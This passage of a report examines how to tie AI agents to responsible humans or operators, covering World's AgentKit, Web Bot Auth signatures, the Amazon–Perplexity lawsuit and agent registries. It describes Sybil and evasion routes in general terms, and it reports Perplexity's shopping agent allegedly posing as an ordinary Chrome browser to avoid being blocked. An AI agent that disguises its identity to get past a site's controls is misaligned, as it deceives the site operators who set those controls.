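| Free allowance | One agent | 1,000 agents, counted by wallet | 1,000 agents, counted by person |
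|---|---|---|---|
| Exa searches per month | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Exa page requests per month | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| AgentLair emails | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

The operator described at the start of this report, who runs 1,000 agents, would gain nothing from the other 999. Switching to a new wallet wouldn't help either, because the operator would have to register it under the same humanId. If a service bans that humanId, it bans all of the operator's current and future agents.

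The service still has to count correctly. In the code that Pico published, AgentLair reads a person's counter, sends the email and only then raises the counter. If 1,000 agents with the same owner request an email at once, many could read the counter while it is still at zero, and each would get a free email. Developers know how to fix this common programming mistake, but an operator with many agents is well placed to exploit it.

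A service can also use AgentKit without counting each person's use. Browserbase rents out web browsers for agents to control, and agents with a registered owner get a "Verified" browser, which some bot-blocking companies recognise. Browserbase checks that the wallet is in AgentBook, but its documentation mentions no limit per person, so an owner who pays for 1,000 sessions could apparently get 1,000 Verified browsers. The websites they visit receive neither the wallet nor the World ID, so they couldn't link the sessions to one person. Proof of a human owner can therefore make a Sybil attack look more legitimate if the service that receives the proof doesn't pass the humanId on to those websites.

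### Paying per request

Exa's fallback payment uses x402, a protocol named after the HTTP 402 status code. The service responds with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment, usually in USDC. The agent needs a funded wallet, but no account or credit card. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues announced in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were setting up a foundation to promote the protocol.

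Payment limits how much an agent uses because every request costs something. At a cent each, 100,000 requests cost $1,000, whether they come from one person or 1,000 people. That is enough to keep Exa from losing money on searches without identifying anyone. But payment doesn't reveal how many customers Exa has, and it can't divide a scarce resource equally among them.

Suppose a venue sells 500 concert tickets at $100 each and they resell for $300. A tout with $50,000 could send 500 agents to buy every ticket and make a $100,000 profit. A one-cent fee on each request would cost the tout only $5. The venue could remove the profit by charging $300 itself, but fans would still pay the resale price. With a limit of one ticket per person, the tout would need 500 people. In DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, Dominik Clemente of the World Foundation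 makes a similar argument and says that ticket sales need both payment and a limit per person.

### Eighteen million people and 500 hats

When AgentKit launched, World said it had verified nearly 18 million people, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about one person in 450 worldwide. The figure is the company's own count of World IDs and does not show how many of those people have registered an agent. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to attract everyday internet users, though it had just announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and others.

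In June, World opened AgentKit to users of popular agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. It demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats with the slogan "Human in the Loop", limited to one per verified person. Agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and placed the orders. All 500 hats went to buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain, and Unchained reports that nobody got a second hat by using extra agents.

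The demonstration shows that a per-person limit can apply when an agent makes a real purchase. It is a weak test against attackers, because few people would pay someone to get them another promotional hat. World ran the demonstration itself, and the published account doesn't mention attempts to cheat.

Blania announced the newest product, which is for banks, on 19 October at Money20/20, a financial technology conference in Las Vegas, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). It combines AgentKit with the World ID app and a tool for checking that the other person on a Zoom call is real, and World offers it for both a bank's internal systems and its dealings with customers. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the aim as countering fraud. Counting people is a smaller part of the problem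 for a bank than for Exa, because banks already have to identify their customers. An anonymous number can show that an agent has a human owner, but not that the owner is the account holder, so the bank would still have to link the number to the customer.

### What a World ID costs to buy

In May 2023, news reports described a black market in which Chinese buyers could get a World ID registered with the iris of someone in another country for about $30. The company acknowledged that some people had taken money to sign up for World IDs that went to somebody else's phone, and said it was changing the sign-up process to make this harder. The price may be quite different now, more than three years later.

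Still, $30 is 300 times the average price of a phone verification for X. At $30 each, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic first reported would have cost $720,000, compared with $6,240 for American phone verifications. An order that large might also push the price up, because each new World ID needs another person who hasn't been scanned.

If a free request is worth a cent, Exa's allowance is worth $2 a month, and an attacker who pays $30 for a World ID needs 15 months to recover the money. But the same World ID works at every service that accepts it, so with 20 offers as generous as Exa's, the attacker would gain $40 a month and recover the $30 in the first month. The ticket tout would spend $15,000 on 500 World IDs to make $100,000. Clemente says that combining payment with a limit per person "effectively neutralises" spam attacks, but for tickets this is true only if an identity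 costs more than the profit on one ticket.

World has made changes that could discourage people from selling their World IDs. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes how the April 2026 version replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that people can recover. If sellers can use their own eyes to recover a World ID they sold, buyers risk losing what they paid for. Idena discouraged sales in a similar way, and organisers responded by renting accounts instead of buying them.

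AgentKit may make renting easier than it was on Idena, because people don't have to give up their World ID or keep coming back to pass a test. An organiser could pay them to approve a wallet that the organiser controls. The approval takes a moment, and the organiser's agent can sign requests from then on. People who don't use agents would lose little by agreeing, so they might accept much less than $30.

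World's own payments may have added to the supply of people willing to do this. World has given cryptocurrency to many of those it scanned, which attracts people who need the money, have no particular use for a World ID, and so have little reason to refuse the next offer of payment. Brazil's data protection authority objected to the payments for a different reason. In January 2025, it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying Brazilians for scans on the grounds that the money could prevent them from consenting freely, and it rejected the company's appeal the following month.

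### Regulators and people without an Orb

The Defiant lists Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea among the places where regulators have acted against World. The measures varied a good deal:

| Place | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| Kenya | The government suspended scans in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ordered World to delete biometric data collected there. |
| Spain | The regulator stopped scans for up to three months in March 2024. |
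| Portugal | The regulator stopped scans for 90 days in March 2024, partly over the scanning of children. |
| Hong Kong | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning irises and faces in May 2024. |
| South Korea | The regulator fined World's developers about 1.1 billion won in September 2024. |

Spain and Portugal banned World only temporarily, and South Korea fined it but didn't shut it down. The longer-running dispute in Europe is about deletion. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervises World for the European Union, ordered World to offer a deletion procedure that complies with EU law, and World appealed.

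Deleting a user's data is difficult for any system that promises uniqueness. If World erases everything it has derived from Ana's irises, the Orb can't recognise her when she comes back. She could then get a second World ID, and would have two unless World had cancelled the first. Even if it had, she would return with a new humanId and no record of past bans, so a court-ordered deletion would let her whitewash her reputation. World could prevent this by keeping some trace of her irises, but she asked it to erase all such data. Splitting the data among several organisations makes it harder to steal, but doesn't remove the conflict.

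Bans also add to the number of people who go without an Orb scan. Others live far from an Orb, object to the scan or have an eye condition that prevents it. At Exa they lose very little, because they can pay for the requests that others get free. World's hats were for verified people only, and a similar rule for a public service or a vote would be much harder to justify. Clemente says that future versions of AgentKit will accept other evidence, such as passports with chips. That would help many people, but some people have two passports, and an iris scan doesn't show which passport belongs to the person scanned. World would have to find a way to match each person's scans and passports, or let some people count twice.

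Organisations don't fit the system well either. Only a person can pass an iris scan, so an employee would have to register the company's agents. If one employee registered fifty agents, they would share one person's allowance and remain under that employee's humanId after the employee left. A company with 200 employees could get a larger allowance by asking each of them to register a few agents, and it would then look like 200 independent parties.

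### When somebody else has the key

An agent's signature shows that the sender has the wallet's private key, but the sender may not be the agent the owner registered. Agents run on computers connected to the internet and read text written by strangers, so their keys are more exposed than a key that stays on a phone. A thief who copies the key can use up the owner's free requests. If the thief sends spam, services may ban the humanId, and the owner's other agents will lose access too. Services can share humanIds, so a ban could spread to other services.

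AgentKit's checks limit what someone can do with an intercepted message. AgentLair rejects signatures more than five minutes old and stores each random string for a day so that nobody can use it twice. A thief who has the key can still sign a new challenge whenever a service sends one.

If the key to an agent's wallet is stolen, the owner needs a way to cancel the wallet's registration. World ID 4.0 lets people replace the keys to their own accounts, but that doesn't replace the separate key to an agent's wallet. A service may also be slow to detect a cancelled registration. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session starts, and the browser stays Verified until the session ends. Browserbase warns customers to keep the session's web address private, because anyone who has it can control the browser. An owner could therefore lend someone a Verified browser by sharing the address, without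 sharing a key.

Lending is harder to prevent than theft because the owner cooperates. It gains little on a service that counts usage per person, because ten friends who register their wallets under Ana's World ID have to share her 100 searches. If a service only checks that an agent is registered, Ana could vouch for any number of strangers. AgentBook could make this less attractive by having registrations expire every month, so that anyone paying people to lend their World IDs would have to pay them again each time. It could also require a fresh scan of the owner's face before important actions, but agents would then be less useful for tasks such as buying a ticket while the owner is asleep.

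A humanId also provides only weak accountability. Services can ban the person behind it, but a customer who has lost $50,000 can't sue an anonymous number. The customer would need a named owner who is legally responsible for the agent.

### Personhood credentials

World is one version of a more general idea, the personhood credential, which is a digital credential showing only that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments and other trusted organisations issue them. Its 32 authors came from universities, companies and non-profit groups. Two of the three corresponding authors were at OpenAI and the third was at Microsoft. The paper doesn't endorse any particular system and says that the credentials needn't involve biometrics.

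The argument relies on AI being unable to turn up in person as a human or forge modern cryptography. An issuer therefore checks people offline, for example in person or by inspecting a physical document, and gives them a credential they can use online with a zero-knowledge proof. According to the paper, CAPTCHAs, fees and phone numbers are inadequate, and AI can also fake a selfie with a driving licence.

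Adler and colleagues set two requirements. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential and take steps against theft and transfer, such as expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has it. People's activity must also stay unlinkable across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. World ID's separate codes are meant to meet this second requirement. AgentBook's shared humanId doesn't meet it, if it works as the published code suggests. A wallet registration that never expires would also fall short of the first requirement.

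The limit applies to each issuer separately. A state might give a credential to everyone with a tax number, while a bank and World issued their own. If a forum accepted all three, one person could open three accounts. That is far better than 1,000, and accepting several issuers means that no single organisation decides who counts as human. A limit of three accounts would be good enough for free trials. In a vote, though, people with three credentials would have three times the influence of people with one, unless the issuers compared their lists, which would endanger privacy.

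Accepting more issuers also gives an attacker more places to try. If one issuer is careless or corrupt, it can issue 10,000 credentials to people who don't exist, and the zero-knowledge proofs will hide that they all came from the same fraud. A service can cap the number of accounts from each issuer, but it can't tell which accounts belong to real people. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised a related objection to World, that even if its software were perfect, whoever makes the Orbs could build in a backdoor for creating fake people. Buyers of a World ID hat have to trust that nobody has done so.

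Buterin also argued in 2025 that one-per-person credentials could weaken the protection people get from having several accounts, perhaps one under their own name and another for talking about their health. If each service allows only one account per person, people have to choose between them, and a government or employer could force them to reveal the secret that links their accounts everywhere. Cryptography that hides the link from the services doesn't protect against someone who can demand a user's phone. He preferred a system in which people can get a few identities fairly easily but each additional one is harder to get. That would work for a forum where someone wants two accounts, but not for an election, where nobody should have more than one identity.

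Adler and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They say that equal access, free expression, the power of issuers and services, and resistance to attack need careful management, and they recommend pilot projects before wider use. They also warn that without action, services overwhelmed by AI agents may start demanding full legal identification from everyone. This is a serious argument for a limited anonymous credential, but it depends on services accepting the credential when they could ask for a name instead. A separate problem, suggested by the evidence from Idena, is that someone else may be paying for a person's credential. Privacy can make this problem worse, because the payment is harder to notice when nobody can see how the credential is being used.

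## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign requests with their operator's key

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, connects an agent to the company or developer that runs it. The agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a key that the operator has published on its own domain. The protocol does not cover the user behind the agent, whereas World's AgentKit connects an agent to an anonymous person.

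### Why a name is not enough

Suppose a visitor to an online shop opens 40 product pages in a minute and goes straight to the checkout. It might be an assistant comparing running shoes for a customer, or a fraudster's program testing stolen cards. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), the two can behave identically and differ only in intent. (HUMAN sells bot detection.)

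Browsers and bots name themselves in the User-Agent line of each request, but software can put any name there. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking by User-Agent as "trivially bypassed". Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six used names resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local network addresses, much as a person would.

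A visitor's network address is harder to fake, and some operators publish lists of their addresses. But agents often run on rented cloud machines, and a cloud platform's address does little to identify which customer is using it. In the current draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

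Honest agents suffer from this too. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites with a program that identified itself as ChatGPT-User and with an otherwise identical browser. Of these sites, 21% refused the program and another 5% served it a different page. Refusal rates ranged from 18% to 28% across the AI names they tried, compared with 5.7% for an unknown research bot and 0.5% for a visitor identifying itself as Firefox.

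Some of those sites may have refused the test program because it was an impostor. The researchers also sent Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from an address the company publishes, to pages that had refused their copy of it, and it received 77% of them. Evidently, many sites will admit an agent that can prove its identity. The proof in that test was a network address, and a signature could serve the same purpose for operators that have no addresses of their own.

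### One signed request

The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed place on its domain. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key before sending it. The table shows a request from an invented agent to an invented shop, with the operator's web address shortened.

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `GET /shoes/42` | The agent wants the page for a pair of shoes. |
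| `Host: shop.example` | This is the site it is visiting. |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="shopbot.example"` | The operator publishes its public key here. |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the word GET, the shop's name, the page and the operator's name. |
| `created=1790000000` | The agent signed at this time, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. |
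| `expires=1790000060` | The signature stops working 60 seconds later. |
| `keyid="NFcWBst6…"` | This fingerprint picks out the right key if the operator has published several. |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The signature follows this protocol. |
| `Signature: sig=:jdq0SqOw…:` | This is the signature itself. |

The shop fetches the key file from shopbot.example over an encrypted connection and finds the key with the matching fingerprint. It then checks that the signature fits the listed parts and hasn't expired. The check fails if somebody has changed the page or substituted another operator's name. The shop can store the key file instead of fetching it for every request.

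The expiry time matters because other people can reuse a signature. The draft requires the agent to sign only the names of the site and the operator, and recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Anyone who found such a signature in a log file could attach it to any request to the same site until it expired. If the agent also signs the method and page, as in the table, someone who copies the signature can only repeat much the same request. A site can also demand a single-use random string, as with AgentKit. But Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, warned that the signatures might still not be secure enough for this purpose, and proposed tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it.

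A stolen private key is worse, because the operator can't cancel it immediately. The operator can remove the key from its file, but sites will keep accepting it until they fetch the file again, and the draft's sample file lets them wait a day.

### Progress and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the protocol. The group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth*. It adopted the current draft only on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and the details may still change. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

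Disagreement about the group's purpose may explain part of the delay. At a November 2025 meeting, several people asked what problem the group was trying to solve (IETF minutes, 2025). The chairs dropped the planned technical sessions to discuss that question, and one of them acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

Companies started using the protocol without waiting for a finished standard. In August 2025, Lee announced a category of "signed agents" that Cloudflare's customers could recognise, in a post on Cloudflare's blog titled *The age of agents*. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Akamai, which like Cloudflare runs a large network in front of other companies' websites, checks the signatures and lets its customers decide what to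 do with the result. Amazon's cloud business signs requests from a browser it rents to customers' agents, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

Agent makers have been slower. ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. Cloudflare charts the traffic of individual signed agents, but not their share of the total. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature.

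### A thousand operators on one domain

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the request. The signer could be dishonest, and might not be an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the same credentials. The working group's charter also excludes identifying the user and tracking the reputation of particular bots.

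An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and publish a key at a new one. Meunier and Major write that "the protocol does not try to prevent this" because they designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Whitewashing is therefore as easy as it was on Moltbook, though an operator that starts over has no good record either.

The draft treats each host name as a separate identity, so the owner of one domain can create many, such as a1.shopbot.example and a2.shopbot.example, each with its own key file. If the domain costs $10 a year, 1,000 identities cost a cent each, a tenth of the average price of a phone verification for X. If a shop gives every signing operator a daily allowance, that owner gets 1,000 of them.

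The shop could count all names under one domain as one operator. Another 999 identities would then cost almost $10,000. But if a hosting company gives each customer a name under the company's domain, the shop would also count those unrelated customers as one operator. And $10 per domain is still less than the reported black-market price of a World ID.

In practice, the site has to defend itself with a list of operators it accepts. The shop might give OpenAI and a few dozen others generous limits and make all unknown signers share 100 requests a day. The attacker then gets no extra requests from having 1,000 names, but can still use up the shared allowance every morning and leave none for a small honest agent.

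A list also relies on the operators on it to tell their users apart. If someone opens 1,000 accounts with an accepted agent service and sends an agent from each to vote in a poll, every request has a valid signature from the same company, so the website can't tell whether the votes came from one user or 1,000. The agent company might be able to, but the fraudulent accounts at Anthropic show how hard that can be. Amazon's rented browsers have the same problem because one key currently signs for all of Amazon's customers. Until Amazon introduces its planned keys for individual customers, a site must accept them all or block them all. Removing an operator from the list gives it a reason to police its users, but it also blocks the honest ones, and few shops would want to turn away everyone who uses ChatGPT.

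### Who keeps the list

Most website owners have neither the time nor the information to judge hundreds of operators, so they are likely to rely on a list kept by the company that already filters their traffic. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate because 22.7% of websites used it in May 2026, according to a survey cited by Fayolle and colleagues. To get an agent onto Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an operator must fill in a form and comply with the company's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the use of signatures but objects that the design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp".

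A few companies appear to have this kind of power already. Chen and colleagues found that most of the refusals they measured came from a small number of intermediaries. In 88% of the cases where a site refused an AI fetcher, the refusal wasn't listed in robots.txt, the file where sites state their rules for bots. Some owners may not know that their sites are turning agents away.

At the IETF meeting, Daniel Gillmor feared that the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers", because the contest between websites and evasive bots would continue. Mark Nottingham saw advantages in bot identity but also thought it could concentrate the market, because reputations build up over time. Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that is meant to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself,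 a shop can show it different prices.

People who run their own agents can publish a key as easily as OpenAI can, but no site has a reason to put them on its list. Signing with a personal domain would also make them recognisable on every site their agent visits, and the draft warns that a key tied to one individual makes tracking easier. A company whose agent runs on its users' computers can't safely put its private key in every copy, because any user could extract the key and sign requests in the company's name.

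The protocol's defenders reply that nobody needs permission to publish a key or check a signature, that free software exists for both, and that a small operator can afford a key more easily than its own block of network addresses. Thibault Meunier told the meeting that fair access for bots was one of the aims. Defenders also point out that a site doesn't have to use Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare has published a format for lists that anyone can maintain, with a demonstration in which a web server loads several at once. A group of universities could keep a list of research crawlers, for instance, and a news site could accept that list and ignore Cloudflare's.

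The draft also says that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender and gives a site no grounds for treating the request differently. That would protect the Consumer Reports bot if sites complied, but the standard has no way to enforce this. Cloudflare itself has argued for anonymous credentials to protect websites without giving up users' privacy.

These replies show that the protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper. They are less convincing about whether one will emerge in practice, because a site owner who pays a network company to handle bots will probably keep the company's default settings. An early *DRAFT Charter* said that the architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points'". The approved version commits only to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Any bottleneck is more likely to come from default settings than from the architecture.

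### Amazon against Perplexity

Web Bot Auth is for operators who want websites to recognise their agents. The AI company Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise its shopping agent, and Amazon sued. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and shops through the user's own Amazon account. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

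Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

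Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. It also alleged harm to the shopping experience and to privacy, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity's case was that customers may use their own accounts and had asked the Assistant to help them do so.

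The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal. Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* that Amazon urged the appeals court in April to uphold the injunction, calling Comet "a textbook violation" of the law.

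On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The institute had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law. The judges also thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents.

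Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The Assistant may therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the district court.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to hide what they are. If the user is the one accessing the store, whether the Assistant identified itself hardly matters under these two laws. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other legal contexts. A claim that Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service might have a different outcome. Amazon also remains free to try to detect and block the Assistant, because lifting the order against Perplexity doesn't oblige Amazon to serve its agent.

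For now, a company in Perplexity's position has little reason to sign its requests. A signature would let Amazon block the Assistant with certainty, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that many other sites would also refuse a request because it carries an AI name. Websites could change this by offering signed agents benefits such as higher limits or fewer puzzles.

Amazon could limit each customer and trace each purchase without the Assistant's name, because every order went through an account with a payment method and a delivery address. But it couldn't tell whether the customer or the software had clicked the button, which a signature from Perplexity would have shown. On a site without user accounts, the same signature would show only that the request came from one of Perplexity's users, and the site would need a separate credential to learn which one.

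## Registering each agent to a responsible owner

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the company that runs an agent, but not the customer who sent it. Registering every agent to an owner would give each one an identifier traceable to a person or company responsible for it, much as a number plate is traceable to a car's registered keeper.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a register of agents. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Its only author, Christopher Drake, also runs the one company listed as enrolling agents under the design, the test version of its central registry, and the two services listed as accepting its credentials.

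### Names, registrars and chips

The structure resembles that of internet domain names. A governance body would set the rules, a single operator would keep the central registry, and competing companies called registrars would enrol agents. Each agent gets a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. Drake made the identifiers meaningless so that people wouldn't register thousands and keep only those that looked like words or lucky numbers. Registrars can sell readable names separately, but the basic identifier is free.

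To enrol at the highest level, an agent needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs. Each chip has a built-in key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. Enrolment has three main steps:

1. The registrar checks that a recognised manufacturer issued the chip's certificate.
2. The registrar encrypts a random number so that only this chip can recover it, and uses the number to confirm that the chip has created a new signing key inside itself.
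3. The registrar sends a fingerprint of the built-in key to the central registry, which refuses the enrolment if the chip already backs another identity.

The agent can then prove control of its identity by signing a fresh challenge with the new key, which nobody can copy off the chip. The registrar responds with a token that lasts about five minutes. The agent also has to sign each request that uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

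An owner can attach several chips to one identity as backups. Someone who loses the only chip loses control of the identity for good. Drake chose this rule because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a chip and take over somebody else's identity.

Agents without a TPM can also enrol, at levels that give different assurances:

| Where the agent keeps its key | Drake's name for the level | What a second identity requires |
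|---|---|---|
| A TPM in a computer | Sovereign | Another chip |
| A physical security token, such as a YubiKey | Portable | Another token |
| A protected area of a device's processor | Enclave | Often just another key |
| A virtual chip from a cloud company | Virtual | Another virtual chip |
| Ordinary software | Declared | Another key |

### One identity per chip

Even at the two highest levels, the limit applies to devices, not people. Someone with a laptop and a desktop can register two agents, and a company with 1,000 office computers can register 1,000. The registry has no record that these agents share an owner.

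An attacker can also buy security tokens. If they cost $30 each, 24,000 identities would cost $720,000, the same as 24,000 World IDs at the reported black-market price. But tokens are easier to get, because the attacker can order them instead of finding 24,000 people willing to have their irises scanned. An attacker who already controls 10,000 infected PCs might be able to enrol the PCs' chips without buying anything. The registry never releases a chip, so the PCs' owners could not then use those chips to register identities of their own.

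Honest companies may find the limit harder to work within. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, which have virtual chips. A company with 50 legitimate agents would therefore be treated the same as someone with 50 fake ones, unless it bought 50 tokens and found somewhere to plug them in.

The limit also depends on honest registrars. A corrupt registrar could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and the central registry would accept them as long as they were all different. Drake concedes that checking for duplicates "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar."

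Chips make whitewashing more expensive, because a banned agent needs a new device to return at the same level, but the price may be too low to deter a large theft. In the earlier example from Gatta and colleagues, an agent could gain $4,500 by stealing from a client and still be $4,470 ahead after buying a new $30 token. The owner of a well-regarded agent could also sell the device, and the agent's reputation with it, because whoever holds the chip can sign as the agent.

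### From April to October

Drake changed the design considerably in 2026:

| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Intended status | Internet standard | Experimental |
| Claimed limit | One device for each identity | One chip or token for each identity, at the top two levels only |
| Registries | Several, including some run by a single organisation | One |
| Who can retire an identity | Its operator, its registrar or a disputes process | Only someone with the agent's key |
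| Owner's contact details | Optional email address in the agent's record | Not allowed in the registry's record |

In April, Drake wrote that "creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices", but the same design let agents enrol using only software. One chip could also back a separate identity in each registry. The October version corrects the claim and prevents anyone from reusing a chip this way, but it makes everyone depend on a single registry.

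The other changes make the system less useful for finding a responsible owner. The April version was already inconsistent about who would hold the operator's email address. It listed the address among the details the central registry keeps, but a later passage on privacy said that only the registrar would have it. That version would still have given law enforcement and a disputes process access to private data. Under the October version, registrars can choose whether to collect contact details, and nobody has the authority to revoke an agent's identity.

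Drake wants the registry to record only that an agent is the same one as before, and to let services judge the agent's behavior. This division is defensible, and it keeps a registrar from silencing an agent it dislikes. A service can still ban an identifier permanently. But the system doesn't identify agents' owners, so someone else would have to. A customer who has lost $50,000 could look up the agent and find that the registrar had never asked who owned it.

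The software is also at an early stage. In October, the test registry could create identities and check for duplicates, but it could not yet transfer or retire identities. Drake had tried the enrolment method described above on only four chips.

### Tracing a purchase to its buyer

Delegation credentials connect an agent to an owner more directly. A delegation is a signed statement that an agent may act for a principal, within stated limits. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a chain of signed statements, based on the login systems that many websites already use. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

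Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy her some running shoes:

1. Ana logs in to her bank, which signs a statement that she is its customer.
2. The company that runs the agent signs a statement that describes the agent and includes its public key.
3. Ana signs a permission for this agent to spend up to $150 on shoes before 6 p.m. on Friday.
4. The agent finds a pair for $120, signs the order and attaches the three statements.
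5. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the order is within Ana's limits, and looks up whether she has cancelled the permission.

If Ana later denies authorising the purchase, the shop can show her signature. If the agent had ordered a $400 pair, the shop could not show that she had permitted it and would probably have to take the shoes back. The chain therefore helps settle who should bear a loss, as well as who was involved.

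If Ana cancels the permission at noon on Thursday, a shop that checks for cancellations on every order will refuse the agent a minute later. A shop that downloaded the list at 11:30 and updates it hourly could accept an order until 12:30. The spending limit has a similar weakness, because the agent could spend $150 at each of two shops before either learned of the other purchase. Someone who sees all of Ana's payments, such as her bank, would have to keep a running total.

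*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes the ABCD framework, which puts these permissions on a blockchain. The letters stand for four kinds of evidence about an agent: a fingerprint of its algorithm, measurements of its behaviour, its cryptographic key, and its delegation from a human owner. In the paper's main example, Alice lets a trading agent called AgentX make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Her wallet software carries out a trade only if she owns the agent, has granted the permission, and hasn't revoked it or let it expire. Trades above $10,000 also have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes.

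On day 15, a monitoring system detects that AgentX is taking 280 milliseconds to respond instead of its usual 200, a possible sign that someone has swapped its model. AgentX has just submitted a $50,000 trade. Alice revokes its permission five blocks later. The revocation takes about 20 more blocks to become final, so it takes effect at block 25, before the trade can go through at block 64.

To be sure of stopping the trade, Alice has to act within 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. The paper's proof treats a revocation at any point in the 64 blocks as early enough, but its own example contradicts this. AgentX could also have avoided the wait by making five trades of $10,000, because the delay depends on the size of each trade and the formal conditions don't include a running total.

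The two designs differ most in who vouches for the owner. South and colleagues rely on an organisation that already has the user as a customer. Creating 1,000 false users would be difficult if that organisation is a bank, but would cost $100 if it is a website that opens an account after a 10-cent phone check. Under ABCD, owners can use identifiers they generate themselves, so "Alice" may be just another key. One person could invent 1,000 owners and give each an agent.

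One of the paper's theorems is titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but according to a remark after the proof, it covers only impersonation. The framework relies on blockchain fees to deter people from creating identities in bulk, but such fees did little to prevent false ratings under ERC-8004. The paper also acknowledges that the system can't make a pseudonymous owner pay more for damage than whatever money was locked up in advance.

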